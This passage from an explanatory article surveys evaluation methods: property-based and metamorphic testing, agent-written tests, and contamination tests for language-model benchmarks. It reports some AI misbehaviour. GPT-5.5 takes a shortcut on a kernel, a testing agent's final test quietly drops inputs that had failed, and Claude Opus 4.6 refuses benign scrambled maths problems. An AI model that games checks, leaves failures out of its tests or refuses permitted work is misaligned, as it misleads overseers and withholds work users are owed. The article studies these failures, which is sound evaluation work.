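where ++ joins two lists. QuickCheck tries 100 random pairs by default. If the tester forgets to swap the two lists on the right-hand side, the tool may report xs = [2] and ys = [−2, 1] as a counterexample on its first test. The mistaken property still holds whenever one of the lists is empty, so a generator that always left ys empty would never refute it.

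QuickCheck varies structure by giving every generator a size bound, n. The standard generators draw whole numbers from −n to n and lists with up to n entries. The bound starts small and grows during the run, so the tests automatically cover a range of lengths. A test could catch the program that sorts only the first ten entries once the bound passed ten.

Small bounds also make coincidences common. With a bound of 10, two integers drawn from −10 to 10 are equal one time in 21 on average, whereas two independent 32-bit integers are almost never equal. But these generators would not expose an overflow, because the numbers stay small.

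Claessen and Hughes found that random sizes exposed errors in their own arithmetic circuits. They had formally verified each adder only at the input widths they used. Random tests covered many more combinations of widths, and often included one they had forgotten to define.

Other input dimensions, such as data type, stay fixed unless the tester changes them. The equation (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) holds for Haskell's whole numbers but not for its floating-point numbers, because of rounding. The tester must choose one data type for each QuickCheck run, so a pass on whole numbers is no evidence about floating-point numbers.

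When a test fails, the tool can simplify the input by *shrinking* it. It tries smaller versions, such as a list with one entry removed, keeps any that still fails, and repeats until no smaller version fails. In 2000, shrinking was an addition to QuickCheck by one of its users, Andy Gill, while Hypothesis does it automatically. For the ten-entry sorter, a long random list might shrink to ten zeros followed by −1. Removing any entry makes the test pass, so the tester can see that the fault begins at length 11.

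Claessen and Hughes defend random generation by citing studies in which dividing the inputs into groups and testing each group found only slightly more faults than random testing. According to one survey they quote, running 20% more random tests would cancel the advantage. That argument holds only if the random generator can produce an input that triggers the fault.

### Preconditions that discard the interesting inputs

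Many properties apply only to some inputs. For instance, inserting a number into an ordered list should give an ordered list, but this property doesn't apply if the original list was out of order. A test that counts such cases as successes can pass without checking anything, which is called a *vacuous pass*.

QuickCheck avoids the simplest form of this problem by discarding inputs that do not meet the precondition and drawing new ones. By default it gives up after 1,000 candidates and reports how many usable tests it found. But discarding also changes the mix of inputs that remain. When Claessen and Hughes tested insertion this way, all 100 tests passed, and the lists had these lengths:

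| Entries in the list | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

Only 19 tests used a list with more than one entry. A list of n different numbers in random order is sorted with probability 1/n!, so the precondition keeps half of the lists of length 2, one in 120 of those of length 5, and about one in 3.6 million of those of length 10. The generator can produce long lists, but the precondition discards almost all of them before the property is tested.

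Claessen and Hughes tested a program for unification, which makes two symbolic expressions equal by substituting for their variables. Many of the properties they checked applied only to pairs that the program could unify. In over 95% of the tests that met this condition, one of the expressions was just a variable, which makes the task almost trivial. The program passed every test, but Claessen and Hughes did not consider it thoroughly tested.

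In both cases, they constructed suitable inputs instead of relying on chance to produce them. For insertion, they wrote a generator that produces only ordered lists. For unification, they made each pair by taking one random expression and replacing different parts of it with variables. The share of trivial cases fell to between 20% and 25%.

QuickCheck can print a table like the one above, but only if the tester requests it. For a held-out check, a useful table counts only the inputs that reached the oracle and has a row for each setting of an axis. Counting all generated inputs would have hidden the problem in both examples.

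### Testing every small input

Random tests can also miss a small input by chance. SmallCheck, another Haskell library, avoids this by trying every input up to a chosen nesting depth. There are only 364 lists of up to five entries when each entry is 0, 1 or 2, so a test can try them all. Those tests cannot expose the ten-entry sorter, because none of the lists is long enough.

Testers who stop at a small bound rely on the *small scope hypothesis*, the idea that most faults show up on at least one small input. Part of this has been proved for sorting networks, which are programs that compare fixed pairs of positions and swap any pair that is out of order. If a network sorts every list of n zeros and ones, it sorts every list of n numbers. Testing with two values is therefore enough at any given length, but the theorem does not show that a result at one length holds at another.

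The same number of tests can cover longer lists if the entries take fewer distinct values. There are 265,720 lists of up to 11 entries made from three values, but only 4,095 made from zeros and ones. The smaller set still includes lists that the ten-entry sorter fails to sort, such as ten ones followed by a zero.

Real bugs give the hypothesis some support. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in the database server PostgreSQL that appears on a table of three rows. Another, in the database ArangoDB, appears when a text-replacement function receives an empty string. QuickCheck's tests of two theorem provers found three bugs, caused by unstated assumptions that no clause was empty and that no clause repeated a term.

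These examples make the hypothesis look stronger than it is, because the tools searched among small inputs. The PostgreSQL test never generated a table with more than nine rows, so it could not have found a fault that needs a thousand. Hypothesis also shrinks failing inputs before it reports them.

Counterexamples usually involve a threshold. The kernel that keeps its running total in a 16-bit format adds ones correctly only up to 2,048. The job scheduler cronie allows at most 1,000 environment settings per file, so a mistake in enforcing that limit would show only near 1,000. Sometimes a tester can lower the threshold instead of enlarging the input. If a kernel's block size is adjustable, setting it to 4 and trying every length up to 9 covers full blocks, partial blocks and several blocks together.

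### Leaving features out at random

If every test uses every feature, the tests never vary which features are present, so they can miss a fault in one feature that another feature hides. *Swarm testing* addresses this by switching off a random selection of features before generating each test.

Suppose a test consists of 50 commands drawn uniformly at random from ten kinds, and a fault appears only if the test includes a "save" but no "reset". Only about 0.5% of tests (0.9⁵⁰) have no reset, so few can expose the fault. If the tester instead switches off each kind of command with probability one half before generating each test, a quarter of the tests allow saves but not resets. Nearly all of those include a save, so the chance that a test can expose the fault rises to about 25%.

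Swarm testing also makes large combinations of features rarer. Suppose a fault needs five particular kinds of command. About 97% of ordinary tests include all five, but swarm testing leaves all five switched on in only one test out of 32, so it takes 95 tests to have a 95% chance of getting at least one with all five. An evaluator who doesn't know which kind of fault to expect can divide the budget between tests with every feature available and tests with a random subset.

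### Inputs whose parts constrain each other

Drawing every part of an input independently often produces an invalid input. Multiplying two matrices, for example, requires the first to have as many columns as the second has rows. *Einsum notation* generalises this to arrays with any number of dimensions. It writes matrix multiplication as

A(i, j) = B(i, k) · C(k, j),

where the program sums over k because k does not appear on the left. Every index on the left must also appear on the right, and an index that appears twice must have the same size in both places.

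In *TENSURE*, Mahathevan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two compilers that turn such expressions into code for sparse arrays, which consist mostly of zeros. They first tried a generator that followed the grammar of the notation but not these constraints, and only about 3.3% of its million expressions were valid. Their own generator chooses the indices for the input arrays, picks the output's indices from those, and draws one size for each index to use wherever that index appears, so every expression is valid.

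The sizes are also meant to differ between indices, which helps expose indexing faults like the one that square matrices hid.

However, one step of the procedure rules out valid inputs. If the program has to sum over an index that appears in only one input array, the generator adds the index to a second array. Mahathevan and colleagues call the original form ill-defined, but einsum notation normally allows it. For example, A(i) = B(i, j) adds up each row of B. Their generator never produces a plain row sum, so even if every input it produces is correct, it could not expose a fault that affects only row sums.

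In six hours they ran about 267,000 expressions through TACO, one of the two compilers. TACO did not accept 236,000 of them, probably often because it supports only part of the notation. About 65% of the rest caused a crash or inconsistent results, including 5,758 cases in which the compiler silently produced wrong code. These figures count failures, and a single fault can cause thousands of them. TACO is also a research prototype that no one maintains any more, so its failure rate is weak evidence about production compilers.

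### Agents that write property-based tests

Writing good properties and generators takes time, but language models can now do much of the work. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, infers properties, tests them with Hypothesis and reviews the failures. They ran it on 933 modules from 100 packages, and it produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

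The researchers reviewed 50 reports, sampled from the 80% that a model had ranked highest. They judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be worth reporting to the developers. One bug was in a function that is meant to split a dictionary into chunks but returns the first chunk every time. A test that varies the size and puts the chunks back together exposes this bug, which a dictionary that fits into one chunk would probably hide.

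Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent, using Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that included compilers, databases and software for serving language models. Many of these take text in their own language, so the agent had to write generators for valid queries, configuration files or C++ programs. The researchers checked its findings and reported 180 bugs:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Developers confirmed a new bug | 65 |
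| Developers confirmed a bug that others had also reported | 44 |
| Developers rejected the report | 3 |
| Still pending | 68 |

Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors. The other 156 were wrong results, which a generator cannot expose without an oracle.

The rejection rate is low because of the filtering before each report. In a separate comparison, the researchers sampled 30 distinct failures from the agent's tests and judged nine (30%) to be genuine. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. An evaluator who used such tests as a pass-or-fail check without reviewing them would probably reject many correct programs.

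The agent's tests can also be too narrow. It is instructed to leave out valid inputs rather than generate invalid ones, which reduces false alarms but can keep an input dimension from varying. In the PostgreSQL test, the agent discarded every query the server rejected, so the test could not detect a server that wrongly rejects valid queries.

In one session, the agent found that a PyTorch function failed when given no dimensions to rearrange. It reported the failure, but its final test no longer generated such calls, so anyone who ran only that test would have seen a pass. Naziri and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's reports and recording which inputs it excludes. For a held-out check, each exclusion should also match something in the specification.

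### Relations between outputs

Some properties can be checked on a single output, such as whether a list is in order. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running a program again on a related input and comparing the results. A *metamorphic relation* is a rule for how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a particular way. The tester does not need to know the right output for either input.

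One example from Chen and colleagues is a program that finds a number in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the search range. The program skips one entry too many whenever it moves to the right, but it still correctly returns position 6 when asked for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. They use that result to choose two more searches, for the neighbours 18 and 40. These should return positions 5 and 7, but the program finds neither number.

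Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, that a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness. A violation reveals a fault, but a wrong program may still satisfy the relation.

Let T be the change that turns an input x into a related input T(x). If the submitted program is right on both, the relation holds. A violation therefore requires x or T(x) to be in the disagreement region, D, and the wrong output must also break the relation. Checking a relation requires no answer key, but T may not vary the input dimension that matters. For example, reordering a ten-entry list always gives another ten-entry list, so it cannot expose the ten-entry sorter.

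Two of the operations from the kernel benchmarks show the other requirement. Suppose a softmax kernel receives rows of H numbers and returns 1/H everywhere. Suppose also that a kernel for ReLU returns its input unchanged. Here are some conditions that a correct softmax p or a correct ReLU f must meet:

| Condition | What it changes in the input | Wrong kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding c to every entry leaves p the same | The overall level | Always 1/H | Pass |
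| Reordering the entries reorders p in the same way | The order | Always 1/H | Pass |
| The entries of p add up to 1 | Nothing | Always 1/H | Pass |
| Adding t to entry i multiplies pᵢ/pⱼ by eᵗ for every other j | One entry relative to the others | Always 1/H | Fail |
| f(cx) = c·f(x) for c above 0 | The magnitude | Returns x | Pass |
| f(x) − f(−x) = x | The sign | Returns x | Fail |

A kernel that ignores its input can meet the first three softmax conditions, but it fails the fourth, which requires the output to change. For the row (0, 0), softmax gives ½ and ½. Adding ln 3 to the first entry must triple the ratio of the first output to the second, which gives ¾ and ¼, but the faulty kernel still returns ½ and ½. Because the condition compares ratios, it also works on rows so long that every output is smaller than KernelBench's tolerance.

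Only softmax meets the second, third and fourth conditions on every row. Reordering a row of equal numbers changes nothing, so its outputs must all be equal, and each must be 1/H for them to add up to 1. The tester can build any other row from this one by changing one entry at a time. The fourth condition then fixes every ratio pᵢ/pⱼ at exp(xᵢ − xⱼ), and the third fixes the total. But a real test samples only some rows. At H = 256, the kernel that pads the tail with zeros is correct and meets every condition in the table, so the evaluator still has to vary the length.

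Multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so ReLU's output scales by the same number. The faulty kernel, which returns its input, also passes this test. A test can catch the fault by negating the input and subtracting the new output from the original one. The difference is max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x for ReLU, but x − (−x) = 2x for the faulty kernel. This check would have exposed GPT-5.5's shortcut without a reference program, provided that the test used the shape that triggers it.

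The weaker conditions fail to catch these kernels because any constant function satisfies f(T(x)) = f(x), whatever T is, and any function that copies its input satisfies f(T(x)) = T(f(x)). Adding more relations of these two forms can't rule out either solution. The evaluator also needs relations that require the output to change, and to change differently from the input.

Even those may let other wrong answers through. A kernel that returns x/2 satisfies both ReLU relations, since x/2 − (−x/2) = x, but the known answer f(1) = 1 excludes it. If a function treats each number separately, the scaling relation means it must multiply positive numbers by some constant a and negative ones by some constant b. The sign relation requires a + b = 1, and the known answer makes a equal to 1, so b = 0 and the function is ReLU. A few exact answers can therefore be valuable alongside many metamorphic tests.

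The same problem occurs in ordinary software. Maaz and colleagues reported a bug in a function that should compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data, but returned the same hash for every list. A test that reordered a list and expected the same hash would have passed. The agent found the bug because it required different inputs to have different hashes.

### Metamorphic tests of language models

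Checking a language model's answers normally requires people to label the correct ones. Terragni's *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) argues that metamorphic testing can reduce this labeling, because a tester defines a relation once and can then apply it to any number of inputs. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports the largest trial so far, which used a tool called LLMorph to run about 560,000 tests.

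They collected 191 relations from 44 papers and implemented 36. They used these to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, models from 2023 and 2024, on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two things in a text are related. The tool edits an input, gives the model both versions and compares its answers.

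On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation. Rates for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%:

| Change to the input | Required result | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Join two implications, A to B and B to C | A and C not judged contradictory | 0% |
| Add extra spaces | Same answer | 12% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Same answer | 19% |
| Replace words with antonyms | Different answer | 27% |
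| Add a negation | Different answer | 27% |
| Remove keywords | Different answer | 39% |
| Swap two things whose relation has a direction | Opposite relation | 80% |

A relation with no violations may simply be easy to satisfy. A model that answered "neutral" to every question would never violate the relation in the first row. It would also satisfy every relation that requires the answer to stay the same, which Cho and colleagues found to be the most common kind in the literature.

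All four relations in the table that require a different or opposite answer had above-average violation rates. This may be because they expose faults the others miss, or because the relations themselves are more often wrong. For example, removing a keyword from a passage does not always change the right answer to a question about it.

The 80% figure is also hard to interpret. Cho and colleagues name that relation as one of the most effective, with few false alarms, but they also suggest that its high rate may come partly from a task that can have several right answers, where their software may count an acceptable alternative as an error.

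The datasets included correct answers, so the metamorphic tests could be compared with ordinary labelled tests. The model answered the original input incorrectly in about 37% of cases. In 27% of all cases, the answer was wrong but the relation still held, so the metamorphic tests missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers. A model that makes the same mistake on both versions of an input satisfies any relation that requires the two answers to match.

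In another 11% of cases, the original answer was right but the relation failed. Some of these failures are errors that the labelled test could not find. In one example from *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), a passage says that a glacier forms in a cirque, and the question asks which features glaciers form. GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown" at first, but it answered "cirque" after the tool added extra spaces.

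Other violations are false alarms. The researchers checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. The false-alarm rate varied from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause was an edit that changed the text too much or too little. One simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which may leave a question unanswerable. In other cases, the software that compared the answers counted "unknown" and a reply with the same meaning as different.

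Filtering the edits can make a large difference to the results. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, deleted influential words from film reviews and found that a small sentiment classifier changed its verdict on 17.57% of the edited reviews. After they used other models to remove edits that altered the meaning or read unnaturally, the figure fell to 1.71%.

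That drop probably exaggerates the number of false alarms, because the filter also removed valid edits. People who examined a sample from all the tasks and editing methods judged that the label was still right for 66 of the 108 edits the meaning check rejected and 179 of the 189 it accepted.

The filter can also accept an edit that changes the sentiment. One of the paper's examples turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The edit's scores meet both thresholds, but a classifier would arguably be right to change its label from positive to negative.

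## New numbers, new wording and new structure in language-model benchmarks

A language-model benchmark is held out only if the models did not see its questions in training. Developers train models on text from the web, and most benchmarks are public, so test questions or near copies often end up in the training data. Researchers call this *contamination*. A contaminated model can answer from memory, and its score is then a poor predictor of how it would do on other questions.

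Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (*None of the Others*, 2025) list several ways to look for contamination, such as comparing dates, searching the web for the questions and prompting a model to reveal what it has memorised. They consider these checks limited, because developers keep updating their models and questions can leak indirectly. The usual alternative is to change the questions. Evaluators can use more recent questions, paraphrase the wording, vary names and numbers with templates, or edit a question's structure so that it requires a different method of solution.

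### One question, four changes

One of the questions that Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, edited comes from MATH, a public collection of US high-school competition problems. Ten people sit at a round table and three of them are picked at random. What is the probability that the three were in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to pick three people. Ten of these are runs of neighbours, one for each possible middle person, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. For n people, where n is at least 5, the same method gives

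6 / ((n − 1)(n − 2)).

Suppose one model has stored the answer 1/12, and another has stored the formula and uses it for any question about three neighbours in a circle.

| Change | Question | Right answer | Stored answer | Stored formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ten people, three picked | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| New wording | A teacher picks three of ten children standing in a ring | 1/12 | 1/12, if the model recognises the question | 1/12 |
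| New numbers | Twelve people, three picked | 3/55 | 1/12 | 3/55 |
| Newer question | A later exam asks about three red beads on a ring of eight | 1/7 | None stored | 1/7 |
| New structure | The three speak in a random order, and each must sit beside the next speaker | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

New wording catches only recall that depends on the exact text. New numbers and newer questions catch a model that has stored the answer, but not one that has stored the formula, because the formula is right for every such question. The structural edit catches both because the second speaker now has to be the middle one of the three neighbours. This happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is a third of 1/12, or 1/36.

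Anyone who knows mathematics has memorised many formulas. A memorised formula becomes a degenerate solution when the model applies it without checking that it fits the problem. A structural edit can also miss memorisation, because a model that has memorised a second formula for ordered speakers would still solve the edited problem.

Another weakness of newer questions is that they may be harder or easier than the old ones. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Eighteen scored lower on the 2025 exam. The models may have seen more of the 2024 questions in training, or the 2025 exam may just have been harder.

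### What new wording and new numbers reveal

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, is the best-known test with new numbers. It turns questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, into templates in which a program can replace the names and numbers. Models of that time lost accuracy when the numbers changed and, according to Sánchez Salido and colleagues, lost more when the questions also contained irrelevant details. Another 2024 project did the same for MATH and reported relative drops of 58% to 80%. A year later, Huang and colleagues tested 18 models on similar edits, and only the mathematics model MetaMath-13B had a relative drop of that size.

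Changing a number in a question can affect a model's performance differently from paraphrasing the question. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, took translated GSM8K questions that three small reasoning models could answer without writing out any steps. The models may have calculated the answers internally or recalled them from memory. The researchers paraphrased each question or changed one number in it, and gave the model ten attempts.

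Again without written steps, the largest of the three models answered 81% of the paraphrased English questions correctly at least once. After a number edit, it gave the old answer at least once on 32% of the questions, so paraphrasing alone would have missed some possible recall. The 32% fell to 20% when the model could write out its reasoning. Both figures are upper limits on memorisation, because about a tenth of the number edits left the right answer unchanged.

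The good results on paraphrases are evidence against recall tied to the exact wording. Liu and colleagues take them as evidence of genuine reasoning, but a model that matches a paraphrase to a memorised question by its meaning would also pass.

In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) built a system that automatically changes the numbers in arithmetic questions. In one GSM8K question, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. A language model writes this as the formula x + x/d, and the system checks that the formula gives 72. It then picks new values, x = 30 and d = 5, computes the new answer, 36, and edits the text so that "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many". They used only questions that OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS had answered correctly.

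They report that GSM8K accuracy dropped by 12 to 26 percentage points, while two sets of simpler problems, MAWPS and MultiArith, showed drops of 0 to 3 points. But they measure every drop from 100%, and only GPT-OSS had to solve the original questions. The models' actual scores on the originals give a different picture:

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, new numbers |
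|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |

The columns are not directly comparable either, because the renumbered sets leave out the questions GPT-OSS had failed. This is probably why all three models did better on the renumbered MAWPS questions than on the originals. It probably also hides part of the GSM8K drop for Gemma and DeepSeek-R1, so their true losses may lie between the differences in the table and the reported figures. A fair comparison would run each model on the original versions of the same 732 questions.

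Some of the GSM8K drop may also come from errors in the answer key. The system discarded 61% of the GSM8K questions, often because one quantity appeared in several places, and the checks on the rest were mostly automatic. GPT-OSS matched the key on 87.8% of the questions, so errors in the key could explain at most about 12 points.

*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) revisited GSM-Symbolic and found that the model it tested now handles grade-school arithmetic reliably by writing out its steps. Having the model write a program instead made it less robust to new names and numbers. If the model misreads a question, it writes the wrong program, and running that program doesn't correct the mistake.

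### Edits that make the old method fail

Huang and colleagues wanted to test for memorised methods as well as memorised answers. They took 279 of the hardest MATH problems, 164 from the training set and 115 from the test set. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each problem. Both had to stay close to the original text but have a different answer.

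In the simple version, the original method still works, and most of the edits change only the numbers. In the hard version, the original method fails and the solver needs a more demanding one. For example, the students raised the degree of a polynomial, removed a symmetry that had simplified the problem, or made a number so large that trying every case was impractical. A second person checked each answer, and the researchers rechecked every problem on which the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the answer key. They did not let the models run code, because a brute-force search would have solved many of the problems.

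They tested 18 models, the newest from December 2024:

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| Average of all 18 | 54.0% | 51.5% | 34.1% |

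The simple edits lowered scores by 2.5 points on average, and the hard edits by about 20. The paper's abstract gives drops of 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini from the simple to the hard versions. Measured from the original problems, the drops on the hard versions are 15.8 and 14.3.

The small average loss on simple edits comes entirely from the training problems, where accuracy fell by about 4 points. Accuracy on the test problems did not change. MetaMath was the most extreme case, solving 32% of the original training problems but only 7% of their simple edits, while its accuracy on the test problems rose from 5% to 8%. A model that had memorised answers would be expected to show this pattern, and changing the numbers was enough to detect it.

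The hard edits lowered the nine proprietary models' scores by similar amounts on MATH's training and test problems, an average of 19 and 21 points respectively. Either both parts of MATH had leaked equally, or the loss does not depend on having seen the particular problem. The second explanation would fit if the models tend to apply familiar methods in general, but also if the edited problems are harder.

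### Separating memorised methods from greater difficulty

The hard versions are designed to be harder, so a lower score on them does not show that a model memorised anything. The same objection applies to any structural edit that makes a problem harder. Huang and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence to answer it.

The simple edits serve as a control for unfamiliar text. They change the wording about as much as the hard edits do but barely lower the scores, so the larger drop on the hard edits must come from the change in the mathematics. This comparison does not show whether models score lower because they use an unsuitable method or because the problems are harder.

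The researchers read 20 errors on hard versions of problems where the model had solved the original or the simple version. They attributed 40% of these errors to memorisation for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the 40% rate held across all 56 such failures by o1-mini, memorisation would account for about 22 of them, or 8 points of its score, which is half of its drop. But with only 20 errors, the true share of failures due to memorisation could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

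Greater difficulty does not easily explain some of these errors. In one original problem, the task is to find all whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and requires only the smallest solution. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini solved the harder equation but listed every solution, 10 and 13, as the original problem required, instead of giving only 10.

The researchers also counted how often a wrong answer to a hard version was the right answer to the original. This was true of 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors (15%), and of less than 10% of errors for 15 of the 18 models. Greater difficulty alone is unlikely to make a model return the old answer, and no model did this on the simple edits. The count probably misses many cases of memorised methods, since applying the old method to new numbers usually gives a new wrong answer.

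In another experiment, adding the original problem and its solution to the prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the simple edits from 58% to 83%. On the hard edits, it helped o1-mini solve 24 problems that it had failed before, but o1-mini also failed 24 that it had previously solved. The worked example may have misled it on those.

However, a model's results can vary between attempts at the same problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the seating problem with ordered speakers in half of 20 attempts, so its result on that problem would differ between two runs about half the time, even with the same prompt. Huang and colleagues do not report how many results change when the prompt stays the same, so it is unclear how many of the 24 new failures the example caused.

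Another control is to make the same edit to questions that cannot have leaked into training data. Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", making that the correct choice. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and 50% on a university entrance exam that had never been public. Contamination cannot explain the loss on the private exam, so most of the loss on MMLU probably has other causes. A model now has to reject every other option, and it may have learned that "none of the others" is rarely right. The larger loss on MMLU may reflect some memorisation, although the two exams also differ in other ways.

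Zhao and colleagues hide one number in a question, state the original answer as a fact, and ask for the hidden number. For the seating question, they would give the probability as 1/12 and ask how many people are at the table. To find the answer, 10, a model has to solve an equation instead of just applying the formula. This kind of edit does not always make a problem harder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the new questions and checked that each had a single answer.

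Reversal lowered the GSM8K scores of 15 of the 20 models but raised the AIME 2025 scores of 14. The AIME gains may be partly due to guessing, since the number that a reversed question hides and asks for is often small. Mistral-7B solved none of the original AIME 2025 problems in ten attempts at each, but answered 7.9% of the reversed ones correctly.

Zhao and colleagues also found that models from the same family tend to fail the same reversed questions. They argue that if difficulty alone caused the failures, different families would fail on more similar sets of questions. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because related models probably find the same kinds of problem difficult. Their comparison with GSM-Symbolic is more useful to an evaluator, because models that answered a question correctly with new names and numbers still failed many of the reversed versions. A test that changed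 only names and numbers would have missed those failures.

An evaluator can also look for structural edits that leave a problem about as easy as before. If the ten people sit in a row instead of a circle, there are only eight runs of three neighbours, so the answer is 8/120 = 1/15, but the formula for a circle still gives 1/12. Counting the runs is no harder in a row, so a model that reliably solves the original but answers 1/12 here is probably applying the old method. Testing many such pairs, with several attempts at each, would show whether errors come from memorised methods or added difficulty better than making every edited problem harder.

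### When new numbers change nothing

To test for contamination, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) changed the numbers in 159 of the calculation problems in *GeoLaux*, a benchmark of geometry problems with diagrams from recent Chinese high-school entrance exams. They ran five models on both versions and found no significant change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final-answer score moved by at most one point, and the models gave the old answer at most 2.5% of the time.

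This is good evidence that the models had not stored the answers, which is what the test was meant to check. Fu and colleagues go further and call it strong evidence of genuine reasoning. With 159 problems, a drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

Success on the edited problems is weak evidence of reasoning, because the edits kept every geometric relationship the same. In the one published example, the edit doubles the only given length, which doubles the size of the whole figure and changes the answer from 3 + √2 to 6 + 2√2. Like multiplying a kernel's inputs by three, this edit cannot expose a method that works only for inputs with a particular structure.

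The scores for the working support this reading. On the problems with five to eight steps, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the right final answer 84.5% of the time, but the model that graded the solutions rated every step as sound in only 50.5% of them. With new numbers in the problems, these rates were 86.8% and 51.2%. Many answers with flawed working therefore stayed correct when the numbers changed.

In this benchmark, translating 330 of the problems from Chinese into English also made little difference, but every model scored lower on problems that need longer solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 95% of problems that need up to four steps and 71% of those that need at least 13. Problems that need more steps are also harder, so this drop does not show memorisation, but a test that varied only the numbers would have missed it.

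### Gaps in newer models

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It disguised the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways without changing the mathematics or the answer. For example, it reversed the order of the words, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explained how to recover the original text for every disguise except one, which only added double negatives.

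GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, almost entirely because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to manipulate the model. Refusals are failures for a user, but they don't measure the model's mathematical ability.

Open-weight models did much worse. Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B 47%, and Qwen3 solved no problems under some of the disguises that split words into letters. Golikov and colleagues say that their changes keep the difficulty constant, but decoding a scrambled text is extra work. They also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit, which may explain some of these failures.

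To remove the decoding step, they gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open-weight models they tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when they had to solve others first. The proprietary models were less affected. Only the text before each question changed, so neither decoding nor a harder final problem can explain the drop in performance.

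GPT-5.4's small drop in score does not rule out contamination. A model that decodes the text recovers the original AIME problem and can then recall a stored answer. The disguises test whether a model can work with unfamiliar text, and an evaluator would also have to change the numbers to test for stored answers.

The strongest proprietary models therefore now lose almost no accuracy on unfamiliar text, apart from Claude's refusals and a few layouts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along rows, but 65% when it ran up and down columns. New numbers already caused only a small drop in accuracy in most of the models Huang and colleagues tested. That drop remains clearest in open-weight models on GSM8K, where faulty answer keys may explain part of it.

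Structural edits still expose failures in the open-weight models that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026. For proprietary models, the main evidence is MATH-Perturb, but the newest model tested there dates from December 2024, so its scores can't show whether the gap persists in current models. Rerunning its 279 problem pairs would be a cheap way to find out.

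## Cues that stay constant in both training and test: learned goals and conduct

Goals are harder to check than answers to exam questions, because two models with different goals can act alike when both goals favour the same action. If some feature of the situation, the *cue*, accompanies the right behaviour in every training example, a model can do well by responding to the cue without learning what its developers meant to teach. The model will also pass a test drawn from the same source as the training examples, because the cue accompanies the right behaviour there too.

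### A coin that never moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game built to test whether trained agents can handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited. The agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, which means they try actions and favour those that lead to reward, and the coin is the only reward.

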